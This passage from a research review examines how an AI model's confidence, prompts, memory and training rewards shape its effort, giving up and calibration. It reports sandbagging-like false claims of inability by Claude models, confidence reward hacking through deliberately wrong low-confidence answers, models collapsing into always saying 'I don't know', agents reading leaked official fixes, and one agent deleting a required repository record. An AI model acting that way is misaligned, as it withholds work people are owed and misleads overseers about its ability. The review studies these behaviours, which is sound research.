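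To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs. To make the pattern, they averaged Gemma 3 27B's activity on 25 questions it answered correctly with high confidence, and subtracted the average for 25 it answered correctly with low confidence. Adding this pattern should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. On 500 other questions, Gemma declined to answer 66.5% when they subtracted the pattern most strongly and 7.0% when they added it most strongly.

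Between these two extremes, Gemma's correct answers rose from about 20% to 50% of all questions, and its wrong answers rose from about 14% to 43%. Higher confidence produced roughly one new error for every new correct answer. This fits both the view that low confidence can hide ability and the worry that raising confidence produces more false answers.

It is less certain that the pattern represents confidence. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the pattern may represent a tendency to answer rather than a belief that the answer is right. In their statistical analysis, 67% of the effect comes from probability moving from the fifth option, declining, to the real answers. But the model declines when that option is the most probable, so this shift is almost the same as the outcome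 it is meant to explain. A cleaner test would build the pattern from the first run, where the model couldn't decline.

The experiment also did not measure effort. Gemma could write at most three tokens per question, so it could not reason for longer or check its answer. Declining resembles quitting a task before starting it, but a model that has already started may respond to low confidence differently. Applying the same steering to a reasoning model and counting its thinking tokens, checks and early stops would directly test whether low confidence reduces effort.

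### Unrelated text that shortens thinking

Unrelated text in a prompt can make a model think less while its confidence goes up. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on olympiad mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. Each problem appeared alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after another problem in the same chat, or together with a second problem.

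On the mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28,771 thinking tokens when it saw each problem alone and 16,415 after the Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the largest reduction in thinking tokens, 74%, when it answered science questions after another problem, but its accuracy fell by only about one point. Much of the thinking it left out had therefore made little difference to its results. Kimi K2 Thinking, however, wrote slightly more on mathematics problems that followed another problem.

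With the Shakespeare in the prompt, Qwen3-32B shortened its reasoning mostly by checking less. It used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer and 36% fewer after that. The researchers then removed the last 64 tokens of its reasoning and had the model rewrite them with different amounts of unrelated text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no unrelated text, and in 46% with about 16,000 tokens of unrelated text.

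Rodionov and colleagues also asked for the model's confidence in these partial solutions. For reasoning written after the Shakespeare, the model gave its highest confidence rating in 41% of cases with no unrelated text and in 85% with the long passage. The context may have changed confidence and checking separately, so this doesn't show that higher confidence caused the model to stop. But the result is evidence against the idea that the model stopped because it expected to fail. The behavior looks more like the early stopping that overconfidence can produce.

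Asking for more effort did not remove the effect. A prompt demanding maximum effort raised gpt-oss-120b's thinking after the Shakespeare by 14%, but the model still wrote only about half as much as it did with the same prompt and no Shakespeare. The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples containing unrelated text. In the longest chats, its thinking rose from 1,611 to 2,606 tokens, but its accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%. The shorter thinking therefore explains only part of the lost accuracy.

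A long prompt could also make a model stop because it misjudges how much room is left in its context window, the limit on how much text it can handle at once. Lawsen suggested that models may underestimate how much they can write. This is unlikely to explain all of the shortening here, because a few hundred tokens of unrelated text reduced Qwen3.5-27B's thinking by 18%, and that is a tiny part of a modern context window. A tester could keep the prompt the same length and change only the remaining space it states. If the model works longer when told it has more room, it had probably been misjudging the space rather than the problem.

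### Training that puts a price on thinking

Developers can teach a model to think less by rewarding shorter answers. Sun and colleagues describe how differently they train and control effort:

- OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the prompt.
- Qwen3's thinking budget works by interrupting the model's reasoning, so a short run may not be the model's choice.
- DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and context windows, then trained DeepSeek-V4 to reproduce their behaviour.
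- Kimi K3's developers penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget for each problem, including text written in tool calls.
- Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with an adjustable effort value and a cost for every token.

A simple version of such a reward is

reward = success − λ × tokens,

where success is 1 or 0 and λ is the price of a token. If λ is 0.00001, another 10,000 tokens cost 0.1, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose they raise it from 20% to 90% on a moderately hard problem and from 2% to 8% on a very hard one. Training will favour long thinking on the first problem and short thinking on the second, even though longer thinking would quadruple the success rate there. It will also favour short thinking on an easy problem, where the extra tokens might raise success only from 97% to 99%.

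Under this reward, thinking increases with difficulty and then falls, as it did in Apple's puzzle experiments. The similarity shows that a model could learn to do less on very hard problems without estimating its chances each time, just by recognising the kind of problem on which long thinking rarely increased the reward in training. It doesn't show that length penalties caused Apple's result.

A length penalty can also make a model with low confidence try less. The pessimistic agent in the worked example would have made a full effort if effort had carried no penalty. To separate the two causes, a developer could train versions of a model with different length penalties and compare their effort on problems where they state the same confidence. Any difference would then come from the penalty. Changing confidence while keeping the penalty fixed would show whether confidence also matters.

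### Effort that follows difficulty

A model's effort may depend on how difficult a problem is rather than on the model's confidence that it will succeed. Hu and Wang compared how many thinking tokens two gpt-oss models used with how long people took on the same problems. Problems that took people longer tended to take the models more tokens, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.91 across six kinds of task. In 47 of 48 arithmetic comparisons, the models used more tokens on the harder version. Low confidence on a hard problem therefore doesn't necessarily come with low effort.

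The relationship was almost the same at low, medium and high effort. Hu and Wang infer that training, not the effort setting, determines how a model divides its thinking between problems. Their evidence is weak because the setting hardly changed the amount of thinking on several tasks, so it had little chance to change how that thinking was divided. Their statistical tests, each based on 12 pairs of results, were also inconclusive.

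Researchers can predict from a model's internal activity how much longer it will think. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*, trained a probe on reasoning about 600 mathematics problems. After each step, the probe estimates a difficulty score,

d = (ln(1 + r) − m)/(M − m),

where r is the number of thinking tokens still to come, and m and M are the smallest and largest values of ln(1 + r) in the training data. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the probe predicted it accurately on new problems.

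But this definition equates difficulty with remaining effort. A model that is about to give up on an impossible problem has few tokens left to write, so the problem would count as easy. The probe shows that internal activity contains information about when the model will stop, but not why. In a separate test, Tu and colleagues asked models after each step whether the problem was almost solved, still uncertain or missing a key insight. The average rating moved towards "almost solved" as the reasoning went on. This rating is closer to a measure of confidence, but they did not test whether changing it would change how long the models thought.

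*DyCon* uses the probe to shorten reasoning. When the probe estimates that a problem is easy, the method makes the model less likely to write words that begin another check. With this change, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16% to 39% fewer tokens on six sets of mathematics problems without losing accuracy. The method acts on the words directly, so researchers can change how much a model thinks without first changing its confidence.

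Models are also poor at choosing their effort level in advance. When Sun and colleagues let models pick a level from the task description, they did not consistently get better results than with a random choice. The models' estimates of how much work a task needed did not reliably predict when extra work would help, whether those estimates reflected difficulty, confidence or both.

A tester can separate confidence from difficulty by comparing tasks that a model solves equally often when it has to attempt them, but with different stated confidence. If the model does less work on the tasks where it is less confident, difficulty alone can't explain the difference. Kumaran and colleagues made a similar comparison to study when models decline to answer, and found that confidence still mattered after accounting for difficulty.

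### Instructions that offer a way to stop

A prompt can make a model more likely to stop by offering an acceptable alternative to finishing the task. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models tasks with flawed instructions, such as a missing detail or a false assumption. The models had to continue without help in one condition, while in another they could ask a simulated user a question or report an obstacle.

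On tasks involving databases and operating systems, this option raised the success rate of every model. On tasks that used outside services, it sometimes lowered it sharply. These are the results for outside-service tasks with ambiguous wording:

| Model | Success without the option | Success with the option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 51% |
| GLM-4.7 | 73% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72% | 71% |
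| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 35% |
| Qwen3 | 75% | 32% |
| Llama 4 | 68% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 5% |

Bao and colleagues describe the drop as universal, but three of the seven models hardly changed. They report that some agents mistook a service's technical errors for an unclear request and gave up when they could have tried again. They call the option an "Abandonment Catalyst". They also found that agents stopped writing tool calls in the required format, which makes a run fail even if the agent is still trying. Success rates can't show how much each problem contributed. Llama 4's failed runs averaged about one exchange or fewer, but either problem could end a run that early.

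The models had solved many of the same flawed tasks without the option, so their failures with it don't show that they lacked the ability. The researchers did not measure confidence, so the failures don't show low confidence either. An instruction can change how confident a model has to be before it continues without changing its confidence. Wording made a large difference when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma to decline if its confidence was below a stated threshold. With the original wording, it declined less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 new wordings, it declined more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

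### Saying "can't" when the model can

Models sometimes deny abilities they have, for reasons that seem unrelated to their chance of success. In Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, Claude 3 Sonnet told researchers it could draw a cat or a mango with text characters, and sometimes drew the subject unasked, but said it could not draw a bomb or death. The researchers found this difference in about three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects they tried, and never found the reverse. An unpleasant subject isn't necessarily harder to draw, so the model was probably avoiding the subject rather than underestimating its ability, although the word "physically" in the question may have made it less sure. In another test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer said it could not access the internet when a researcher asked it to find photos of them. When the researcher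 asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, it clicked the neighbouring icon instead. Anthropic calls such behaviour "sandbagging-like", but its researchers selected the examples and make no claim about how common the behaviour is or what causes it. A false "can't" doesn't prove either deliberate underperformance or low confidence.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can reduce effort in the same run, so a tester should change one at a time.

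| Possible cause | What a tester might see | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Less work where stated confidence is low, even among equally hard tasks | Change only confidence, then measure thinking, checks and quitting |
| Length penalty | Short thinking wherever extra tokens rarely helped in training | Compare versions trained with different penalties |
| Response to difficulty | Work changes with the size or type of problem | Compare equally hard tasks on which the model states different confidence |
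| Unrelated context | Fewer checks after a first answer, often with high confidence | Remove the unrelated text |
| Misjudged space | Early stops, or remarks about the answer getting too long | Change only the stated remaining space |
| Invitation to stop | More quitting when the prompt offers an alternative to finishing | Remove the alternative and keep the task the same |
| Avoidance or sandbagging | Claims of inability that depend on the subject or purpose | Ask for an equally hard task on a neutral subject |

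## How past failure changes later confidence and effort

A language model's weights, the numbers set in training, don't change while people use the model. Claude could fail the same multiplication problem in a thousand separate chats and approach the next one exactly as it approached the first. Low confidence can therefore reinforce itself only if something carries information about a failure to a later attempt. This could be the text of the current conversation, notes an agent keeps between tasks, or further training on the model's results. Later models could also be trained on published text about what AI systems can't do.

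The evidence for these routes is uneven. Experiments show that errors in a conversation can cause more errors, and that training can push a model into always giving up. The claim that remembered failures make an agent abandon its work is based on observations, not experiments, and the route through published text is conjecture.

### Errors in the current conversation

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a very simple task that went on for many turns. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the researchers named a word and the model added its number to a running total, without writing any thinking text. Most of the models almost always got the first turn right. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within the first 15 turns more than half the time.

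To test whether mistakes caused more mistakes, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a new answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but errors in the history made them less accurate too.

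This effect doesn't require a loss of confidence or effort. The models wrote only a total in each turn, so they could hardly have cut their effort. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training models to predict the most likely next token, because a list full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

The Qwen3 models did not show this effect with thinking switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their thinking text did not refer back to those answers. Asking non-thinking models to write out their steps did not prevent the effect. An agent on a longer job can't ignore its history, because it has to build on its earlier work.

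Agents can also repeat a failed action because it is already in their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat tool calls they have just seen fail, cites an earlier finding that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. Clearing the history would remove the bad example, but also the information about what went wrong.

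Knowing about a past error can help an agent. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning task. After a note that named the error and gave the right value, the models got 66% of the next few unfinished entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value, while leaving the wrong one in place, lowered the share of correct entries from 50% to 44%.

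Runs with the truthful note were also more likely to end before the 24-step limit (about 40%, compared with 20% of runs with the falsified history). These runs got more entries right, so many probably ended because the model had finished the job rather than given up. But the note contained the answer, and the models were continuing another model's work, so the experiment can't show how a model responds to its own unexplained failure.

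In a second test, which used everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues gave models a false message that a completed action had failed. The models then finished 38% of the tasks, compared with 49% when the message correctly reported success. The false message may have made them less confident or led them to repeat an action they should have taken only once.

Recovering from one error may help an agent recover from the next. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of later errors of the same type. Some types of error may be easier to fix, which would produce the same difference, but these agents were clearly not becoming helpless.

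### Confidence after correction

A few studies measured confidence after feedback, which is closer to what the loop requires. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to identify the source of items they had seen earlier and to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Corrective feedback multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.86. For example, a model that rated its confidence above a given level 50% of the time without feedback would do so about 46% of the time with it. Whether a model got an item right did not predict its confidence in that item. The feedback seems to have lowered confidence in general without showing the models which answers to doubt.

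In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, relative to advice that agreed with them. The models were also reluctant to abandon a first answer, and became more confident in it because they had chosen it. A user who wrongly tells a model that it has failed could therefore make it doubt itself too much, but a model that gets no criticism may not doubt a wrong answer enough.

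The contract experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* measures whether a model starts work after earlier failures, but not how hard it then works. To test how failure affects both confidence and effort, a researcher could tell a model that it failed a series of problems, then give it a problem of the same kind that it normally solves, and record its confidence and effort.

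### Notes and memories that outlast a conversation

Many agents store notes about finished tasks and read them before starting new ones. Suppose an agent fails to install a program because of a typo and stores the rule "this program doesn't work here". It then avoids the program, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the rule. This is the low-effort trap from the worked example, with a written note in place of the Beta belief.

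Deleting the note might not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe "error reproduction", a cycle in which a faulty rule shapes how the agent acts, the agent stores a record of those actions, and it later infers the same faulty rule from the record. They found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this cycle, but these don't show that one rule caused another. They also studied errors in general, not low confidence.

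Wang and colleagues compared memory designs and found that stored rules can raise or lower a model's success rate. On a set of text-based science tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 20.0% of the time when it could look up raw records of earlier runs. When it could also look up rules inferred from those runs, its success rate fell to 7.2%. The same addition raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate from 51.7% to 56.3%. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the raw records but writing new guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. With this method, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 30.6% of the time.

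A memory of failure can also prevent more failures if it includes a remedy. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested an agent that repairs a mistake and stores the lesson. Of 185 tasks the agent had previously got wrong, it solved 18.9% in all three later encounters, compared with 9.7% for an agent that only tried again. The method uses extra computing on each repair, so the stored lesson may not account for the whole difference.

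*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest description of failure making an agent give up. It describes Agon, a system in which AI agents plan research projects, run experiments and check one another's work. The developers report that Agon sometimes stopped to wait for a human decision when it had everything it needed to continue, and once lost a night of computing time this way. They call this learned helplessness. In their account, earlier failures changed what the system expected of the task, so that after other agents had repeatedly given up, the agent that assigns the work began to treat further action as futile. At other times, the system announced that a project was ready to write up before key experiments were finished.

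Agon keeps a file on the current state of each project, a file of lessons and a log of experiments, so a record of failure can reach agents that weren't involved in the failure. But the developers don't say that these files caused the system to give up. They also don't report how often it gave up or compare it with a version without these files.

Other explanations also fit the developers' observations. Agon is designed so that the agent assigning work asks the user for help when another agent repeatedly fails, and this design may have caused some of the stops. The developers also describe the system dropping an idea after one negative result, which repeated failure can't explain. The system doesn't always lose confidence when results are poor, since it once treated a test on five episodes as a finished result. In an appendix that Agon generated, one comparison fails 13 times before it produces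 valid data.

Agon's developers could use the method of Pakhomov and colleagues for a controlled test of whether failure notes make Agon quit. They could save Agon's state after several failures and continue from it many times, keeping the failure notes in some copies and replacing them with neutral notes of the same length in others. If the copies with failure notes quit more often on experiments that can succeed, the notes would be a cause of the quitting. Asking each copy to estimate its chance of success would show whether the notes also change its confidence.

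### Training confidence to match results

Further training can change a model's weights, so its effects can last through every later conversation. Developers increasingly train models to state calibrated confidence, usually by comparing what a model says with how its own attempts turn out. Suppose a model has the success rates from the worked example, 80% with full effort and 10% with low effort, and usually makes a low effort. Training could then proceed as follows:

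1. The model states a confidence, makes a low effort and usually fails.
2. A grader marks each attempt right or wrong, without recording how hard the model worked.
3. The reward is highest on average when stated confidence equals the success rate, so training moves the confidence towards 10%.
4. If lower confidence makes the model work even less, its success rate falls, and so does the confidence that training rewards.

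The last step depends on confidence affecting effort, which existing experiments only partly support. If confidence had no such effect, the model would still learn its low-effort success rate, but its effort wouldn't decline further.

A well-designed reward pushes against this. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study rewards that depend on both the answer and the stated confidence c. One of them, based on the Brier score, pays 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the model succeeds with probability p, its average reward is

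p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its actual chance of success, p, and it is then p². An honest model would earn 0.64 on average with full effort and 0.01 with low effort, so the reward favours full effort. Tan and colleagues call a reward "best effort" if a model that reports its chances accurately earns more when its chances are better.

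A reward for calibration alone can favor low effort. Suppose a right answer scores −(1 − c)² and a wrong one scores −c², where c is the model's stated confidence. An honest model with probability p of being right then scores −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.16 with full effort and −0.09 with low effort. The model can do better still by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence close to zero, since it then loses almost nothing. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking", and found that models trained with such rewards selectively used this strategy on realistic question sets.

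Even the better reward does little to encourage effort on problems the model rarely solves. Raising the success rate from 2% to 8% increases p² by only 0.006, whereas a reward for correct answers alone would increase by 0.06. A small penalty on thinking tokens could therefore outweigh the benefit of longer work. The model must also make a full effort at least occasionally for training to reinforce it. If it does so in 1% of attempts and training samples six attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one is a full effort is only about 6%.

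Some rewards also favour low confidence directly. Tan and colleagues examine one that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. If the model's true success rate is 50%, claiming 70% lowers its average reward by 0.055, while claiming 30% lowers it by 0.032, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better by guessing low. In their experiments, models trained with rewards of this kind tended to be less confident than models trained with the other rewards. A developer can therefore lower a model's confidence through the choice of reward, even if the model hasn't failed more often.

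### Teaching agents to predict their own failures

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applies calibration training to agents that take many steps. At each step, the agent states its chance of eventually completing the task. When the run ends, every step gets the same label, success or failure, and a Brier reward scores each stated chance against that label. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on text-based household tasks, with six attempts per task. The average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12, and its success rate did not fall.

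The trained agent could often tell from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. It had learned to form an expectation about a task before doing most of the work, which is the kind of confidence that matters most for the loop. If some of those failures came from poor effort, the agent learned to expect failure on tasks it could do.

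The labels record whether the agent's own attempts succeeded at whatever effort it made, so they can't separate effort from capability. In another version of the training, the labels came from recordings of the agent made before training, one for each game, and described chances of success that further training might already have changed. Still, the agent's success rate stayed the same when its calibration became much better, which is evidence against an immediate downward spiral. Hathidara did not test whether the agent's confidence affected how long it worked.

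### When training settles on giving up

Training can also reward a model for giving up. Guan and colleagues did this to prevent futile work, and Lee suggests that low ratings might teach a model to claim inability. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such training can go wrong. The model receives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate reward for a "fallback", such as saying "I don't know" or undoing its changes. A model that always chose the option with the highest expected reward would attempt a task whenever its chance of success exceeded the fallback reward.

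In one experiment, a small neural network, not a language model, was trained on mazes that all had a route to the goal. Instead of solving a maze, it could go to a safe square that was easy to reach, for a reward of 0.4. Within a few updates of standard training, the network stopped solving mazes and went to the safe square every time. The same happened whenever the researchers set the safe square's reward to 0.3 or more.

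The network couldn't recover because standard training depends on differences between sampled outcomes. As one outcome approaches certainty, the updates shrink in proportion to the probability of the other outcomes. A network that takes the fallback 99.9% of the time hardly ever reaches the goal, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. This closely resembles the low-effort trap in the worked example.

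Arora and colleagues saw the same collapse in language models. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer "I don't know" to every mathematics problem in its training set. In Minesweeper, where the fallback was to avoid mines without clearing the board, Qwen3-4B ended with a 0% success rate. The same model reached 67.4% when training gave no credit for the fallback.

The experiments with the maze network and the language models are the strongest evidence that early failure can lead to lasting low effort, but they don't show that low confidence is the cause. A model can learn to choose a rewarded fallback without estimating its chance of success. The maze network did not output a confidence estimate, and the researchers did not measure whether the language models' confidence fell as they stopped trying.

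Their own method, GracefulRL, avoids the collapse by maximising

(1 − c) log(probability of success) + c log(1 − probability of error),

where c is now the fallback reward. The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to look for successes. In Minesweeper, this raised the success rate to 77.4% and cut errors to 6.0%.

Arora and colleagues trained one Qwen3-4B model to follow instructions about how cautious to be on competition mathematics. When told to avoid guessing, it got 8.9% of the problems wrong, compared with 79.1% when told always to answer. It also got 3.1 percentage points fewer right. It must have declined more than 70% of the problems when told to avoid guessing, and requiring it to answer them would have added very few correct answers. The model therefore seems to have been unable to solve most of the problems it declined.

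A model required to answer could guess instead of making a full effort. The training labels record only whether an attempt ended in success, fallback or error, not how much work came before. The model often wrote that it was not confident before it declined. This is consistent with self-reinforcing low confidence, but the model may also have learned to make this remark when refusing.

### Text about what AI cannot do

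Written accounts of one model's failures can enter a later model's training data. After Apple's puzzle experiments, for example, many people wrote that reasoning models fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks. A model trained on such text might learn to predict that it will fail at the puzzle, even if it could solve it. Goedecke's explanation of underconfidence would work this way. The loop would then be able to continue across generations of models without any model retaining a memory of its own failures.

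The same text could also help, because discussions of the Apple study include solution methods and the criticism that some models had stopped early. The training data also includes reports of AI successes, and models trained on this mix have mostly proved overconfident.

To test this route, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same data, except that the second copy would see neutral passages in place of those about AI weaknesses. If the first copy stated lower confidence and quit more often than the second, but did equally well when both had to work through every task, the passages would have lowered its confidence and effort without reducing its ability. Putting the passages in a prompt would take less compute, but it would test the effect of the current conversation rather than the effect of training.

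### Labelling tasks with full-effort results

If a model learns its low-effort success rate from its own results, developers can correct this with better labels. They would make the model work through each training task several times with a generous budget and use the share of successes as the label for its full-effort confidence. They would also keep the usual label for its confidence at the effort level it chooses itself. The model from the earlier example would learn to say that it has a 10% chance of success if it works as usual and an 80% chance if it works through the problem.

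Requiring a model to attempt tasks it has abandoned takes a lot of computing, much of it on tasks the model can't solve. Suppose a model abandons 40 of 100 tasks but could solve ten of those 40. Five attempts at each abandoned task, at 30,000 tokens per attempt, would use 6 million tokens, including 4.5 million on tasks it can't solve. Testing a random quarter of the abandoned tasks would reduce the total to about 1.5 million. Five attempts still leave doubt, because a model that fails all five could have a true success rate of 45%. Labels for which tasks the model can solve also go out of date as training changes it.

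The problem is worse if developers reward persistence itself, because the model will then continue with hopeless tasks in ordinary use. In the mathematics test by Arora and colleagues, telling the model always to answer added about 23 errors for every additional success. Developers can avoid some of this by using full-effort results only to train the model's confidence, and letting it decline when success is unlikely or not worth the work.

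## Experiments that vary effort while holding the task fixed

Labels based on full-effort results are only as accurate as the test that produces them. To estimate a model's full-effort success rate, a tester has to vary how much the model works on the same task and see whether failures turn into successes. This tests whether effort affects the outcome, which is one link in the self-reinforcing loop. It gives no evidence about confidence unless the tester varies that too.

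### Effort sweeps

An effort sweep runs the same tasks at several effort settings. The tester keeps the model, prompts, tools and grading fixed, so any lasting rise in success must come from something the setting changed.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at different effort levels. Each prompt listed shuffled facts about people standing in a line, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether one person was in front of another. The model answered each puzzle twice, once in the original wording and once with some facts reworded without changing their meaning ("Bob is behind Amy"). Guessing would get half the answers right. The table gives results for the original wording, then the reworded version.

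| Effort | Accuracy, 4 to 1,024 names | Thinking tokens | Accuracy, 2,048 names | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% / 82.6% | 0 / 0 | 67.0% / 67.5% | 0 / 0 |
| Low | 97.7% / 96.9% | 1,014 / 1,545 | 64.5% / 53.0% | 3,623 / 910 |
| Medium | 99.4% / 98.8% | 1,641 / 2,718 | 85.0% / 61.5% | 10,230 / 7,412 |
| High | 99.9% / 99.4% | 2,052 / 3,455 | 94.0% / 65.0% | 15,130 / 16,641 |

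On puzzles with up to 1,024 names, thinking removed almost all the failures. More effort also let the model handle larger puzzles. With 1,024 names, its answers to the two wordings matched only 78% of the time at low effort, but still nearly always matched at medium and high effort.

With 2,048 names, many failures remained. In the equivalent wording, the model at low effort wrote fewer thinking tokens than it had averaged on the smaller puzzles, much as the models in Apple's experiments did. At high effort it wrote 18 times as many thinking tokens as at low effort, but accuracy rose only from 53% to 65%. If the model worked out some answers and guessed the rest, 65% would mean that it worked out about 30% of them. None of its answers was cut short by a length limit.

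These failures don't show how many steps of reasoning the model can manage, because a single fact is enough to answer the question. The question is always about the two ends of the line, and the person at the front appears in only one fact. Jiang and Zhai also presented the facts differently in the puzzles with 2,048 names, so the failures may not be due to length alone.

### When more effort changes the method

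A higher setting may make a model do something different, and a sweep can't tell this apart from doing more of the same work. Sun and colleagues gave agents 44 software repair tasks in an environment that happened to contain each project's later history, including the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol opened the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh, the highest setting they tested for that model. They then removed the history and restricted internet access:

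| GPT-5.6-sol | Low effort | Xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Without the official fixes | 59.1% | 59.1% |

After the correction, the whole gain from higher effort disappeared. In the original environment, more effort had made the model better at finding help that the testers had left there by accident. Some real benefit could still be hidden in the second row, because each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points and the benchmark counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, which penalises long work. Other models gained from effort even with the correction. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, rose from 54.5% at low effort to 72.7% at its maximum.

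Extra work can also spoil a result. In one command-line task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository, and it passed at its lower effort setting. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep.

A model can also lose tasks at a higher setting by chance. On 113 longer software tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 90 at high effort and 85 at xhigh, counting a task as solved if any of four runs succeeded. At xhigh, it solved 7 tasks it had missed at high effort and missed 12 it had solved. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of solving a particular task at either setting. At least one of four runs will then succeed 76% of the time, so the task will be solved at high effort and missed at xhigh 18% of the time (0.76 × 0.24). Sun and colleagues found losses at about the rate that chance would produce, so a tester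 needs many runs per task before concluding that more effort did harm.

### Why an effort setting is a request

Setting effort to "high" is an instruction to work more, but it doesn't fix how much a model works. On the repair tasks without the official fixes, the open model Inkling solved 43.2% with reasoning off, 25.0% at low effort, 38.6% at medium, 45.5% at high and 54.5% at maximum. A sweep that began at low would suggest that success rises steadily with effort. The drop from "off" to "low" was even larger in the original environment, from 63.6% to 18.2%, so it is unlikely to be chance. With reasoning off, an agent may compensate by taking more steps, as GPT-5.6-luna did.

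Testers therefore need to record how much work the model did as well as the effort setting. They can then compare average success between settings on the same tasks, and use token counts to confirm that the settings changed the amount of work. This is safer than sorting individual runs by token count and comparing their success. The model determines the length of each run, and hard problems tend to produce long, unsuccessful runs, so thinking could look harmful even where it helps.

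### Small gains and plateaus

In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested whether more effort would close the performance gap between languages. They translated AI agent tasks from English into ten languages, with the tasks set in simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. All seven agents tested did worse in the other languages. They then ran Claude Opus 4.7 at high and xhigh effort in English, Italian, Japanese and Turkish, and counted a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded. The average gap between English and the other languages narrowed only from 9.2 to 7.8 points.

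More effort still helped. When the results for four kinds of task are averaged, success rose from 74.9% to 78.1% in the other three languages and from 84.1% to 85.9% in English. Because more effort turned some failures into successes in every language, most of the gap between English and the others remained. The effect on the gap also varied by task. In Japanese, the gap barely moved on tasks that test carrying out instructions, from 19.5 to 18.9 points, but fell from 10.7 to 1.9 on tasks that test adapting to changes. The sweep compared only two high settings, so it can't show how much the model would gain over low or medium effort.

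More effort may not close the whole gap. In a separate analysis of Claude's failures, Caciolai and colleagues attributed 34.5% of the gap to faulty translations and 10.1% to grading errors. Working longer can't help a model solve a task that a mistranslation has made impossible.

The results in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* also weakly suggest that Claude quit some tasks early in languages other than English. Compared with English, it made an average of 11.0 fewer tool calls on tasks where its accuracy dropped and 3.6 more on tasks where its accuracy held up. The paper calls this a "give up early" signature, but Claude may instead have misunderstood the request and finished the wrong, shorter task. GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more calls in the other languages and still did worse, so making more tool calls didn't guarantee success.

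Effort made little overall difference to how well models recalled or estimated facts. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked nine reasoning models for 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They found no overall trend in error across low, medium and high effort. Claude Opus 4.5's median error was 23.6% at low effort and 22.9% at high. We would expect this if a model either knows roughly the right figure or doesn't, since thinking can't supply missing data.

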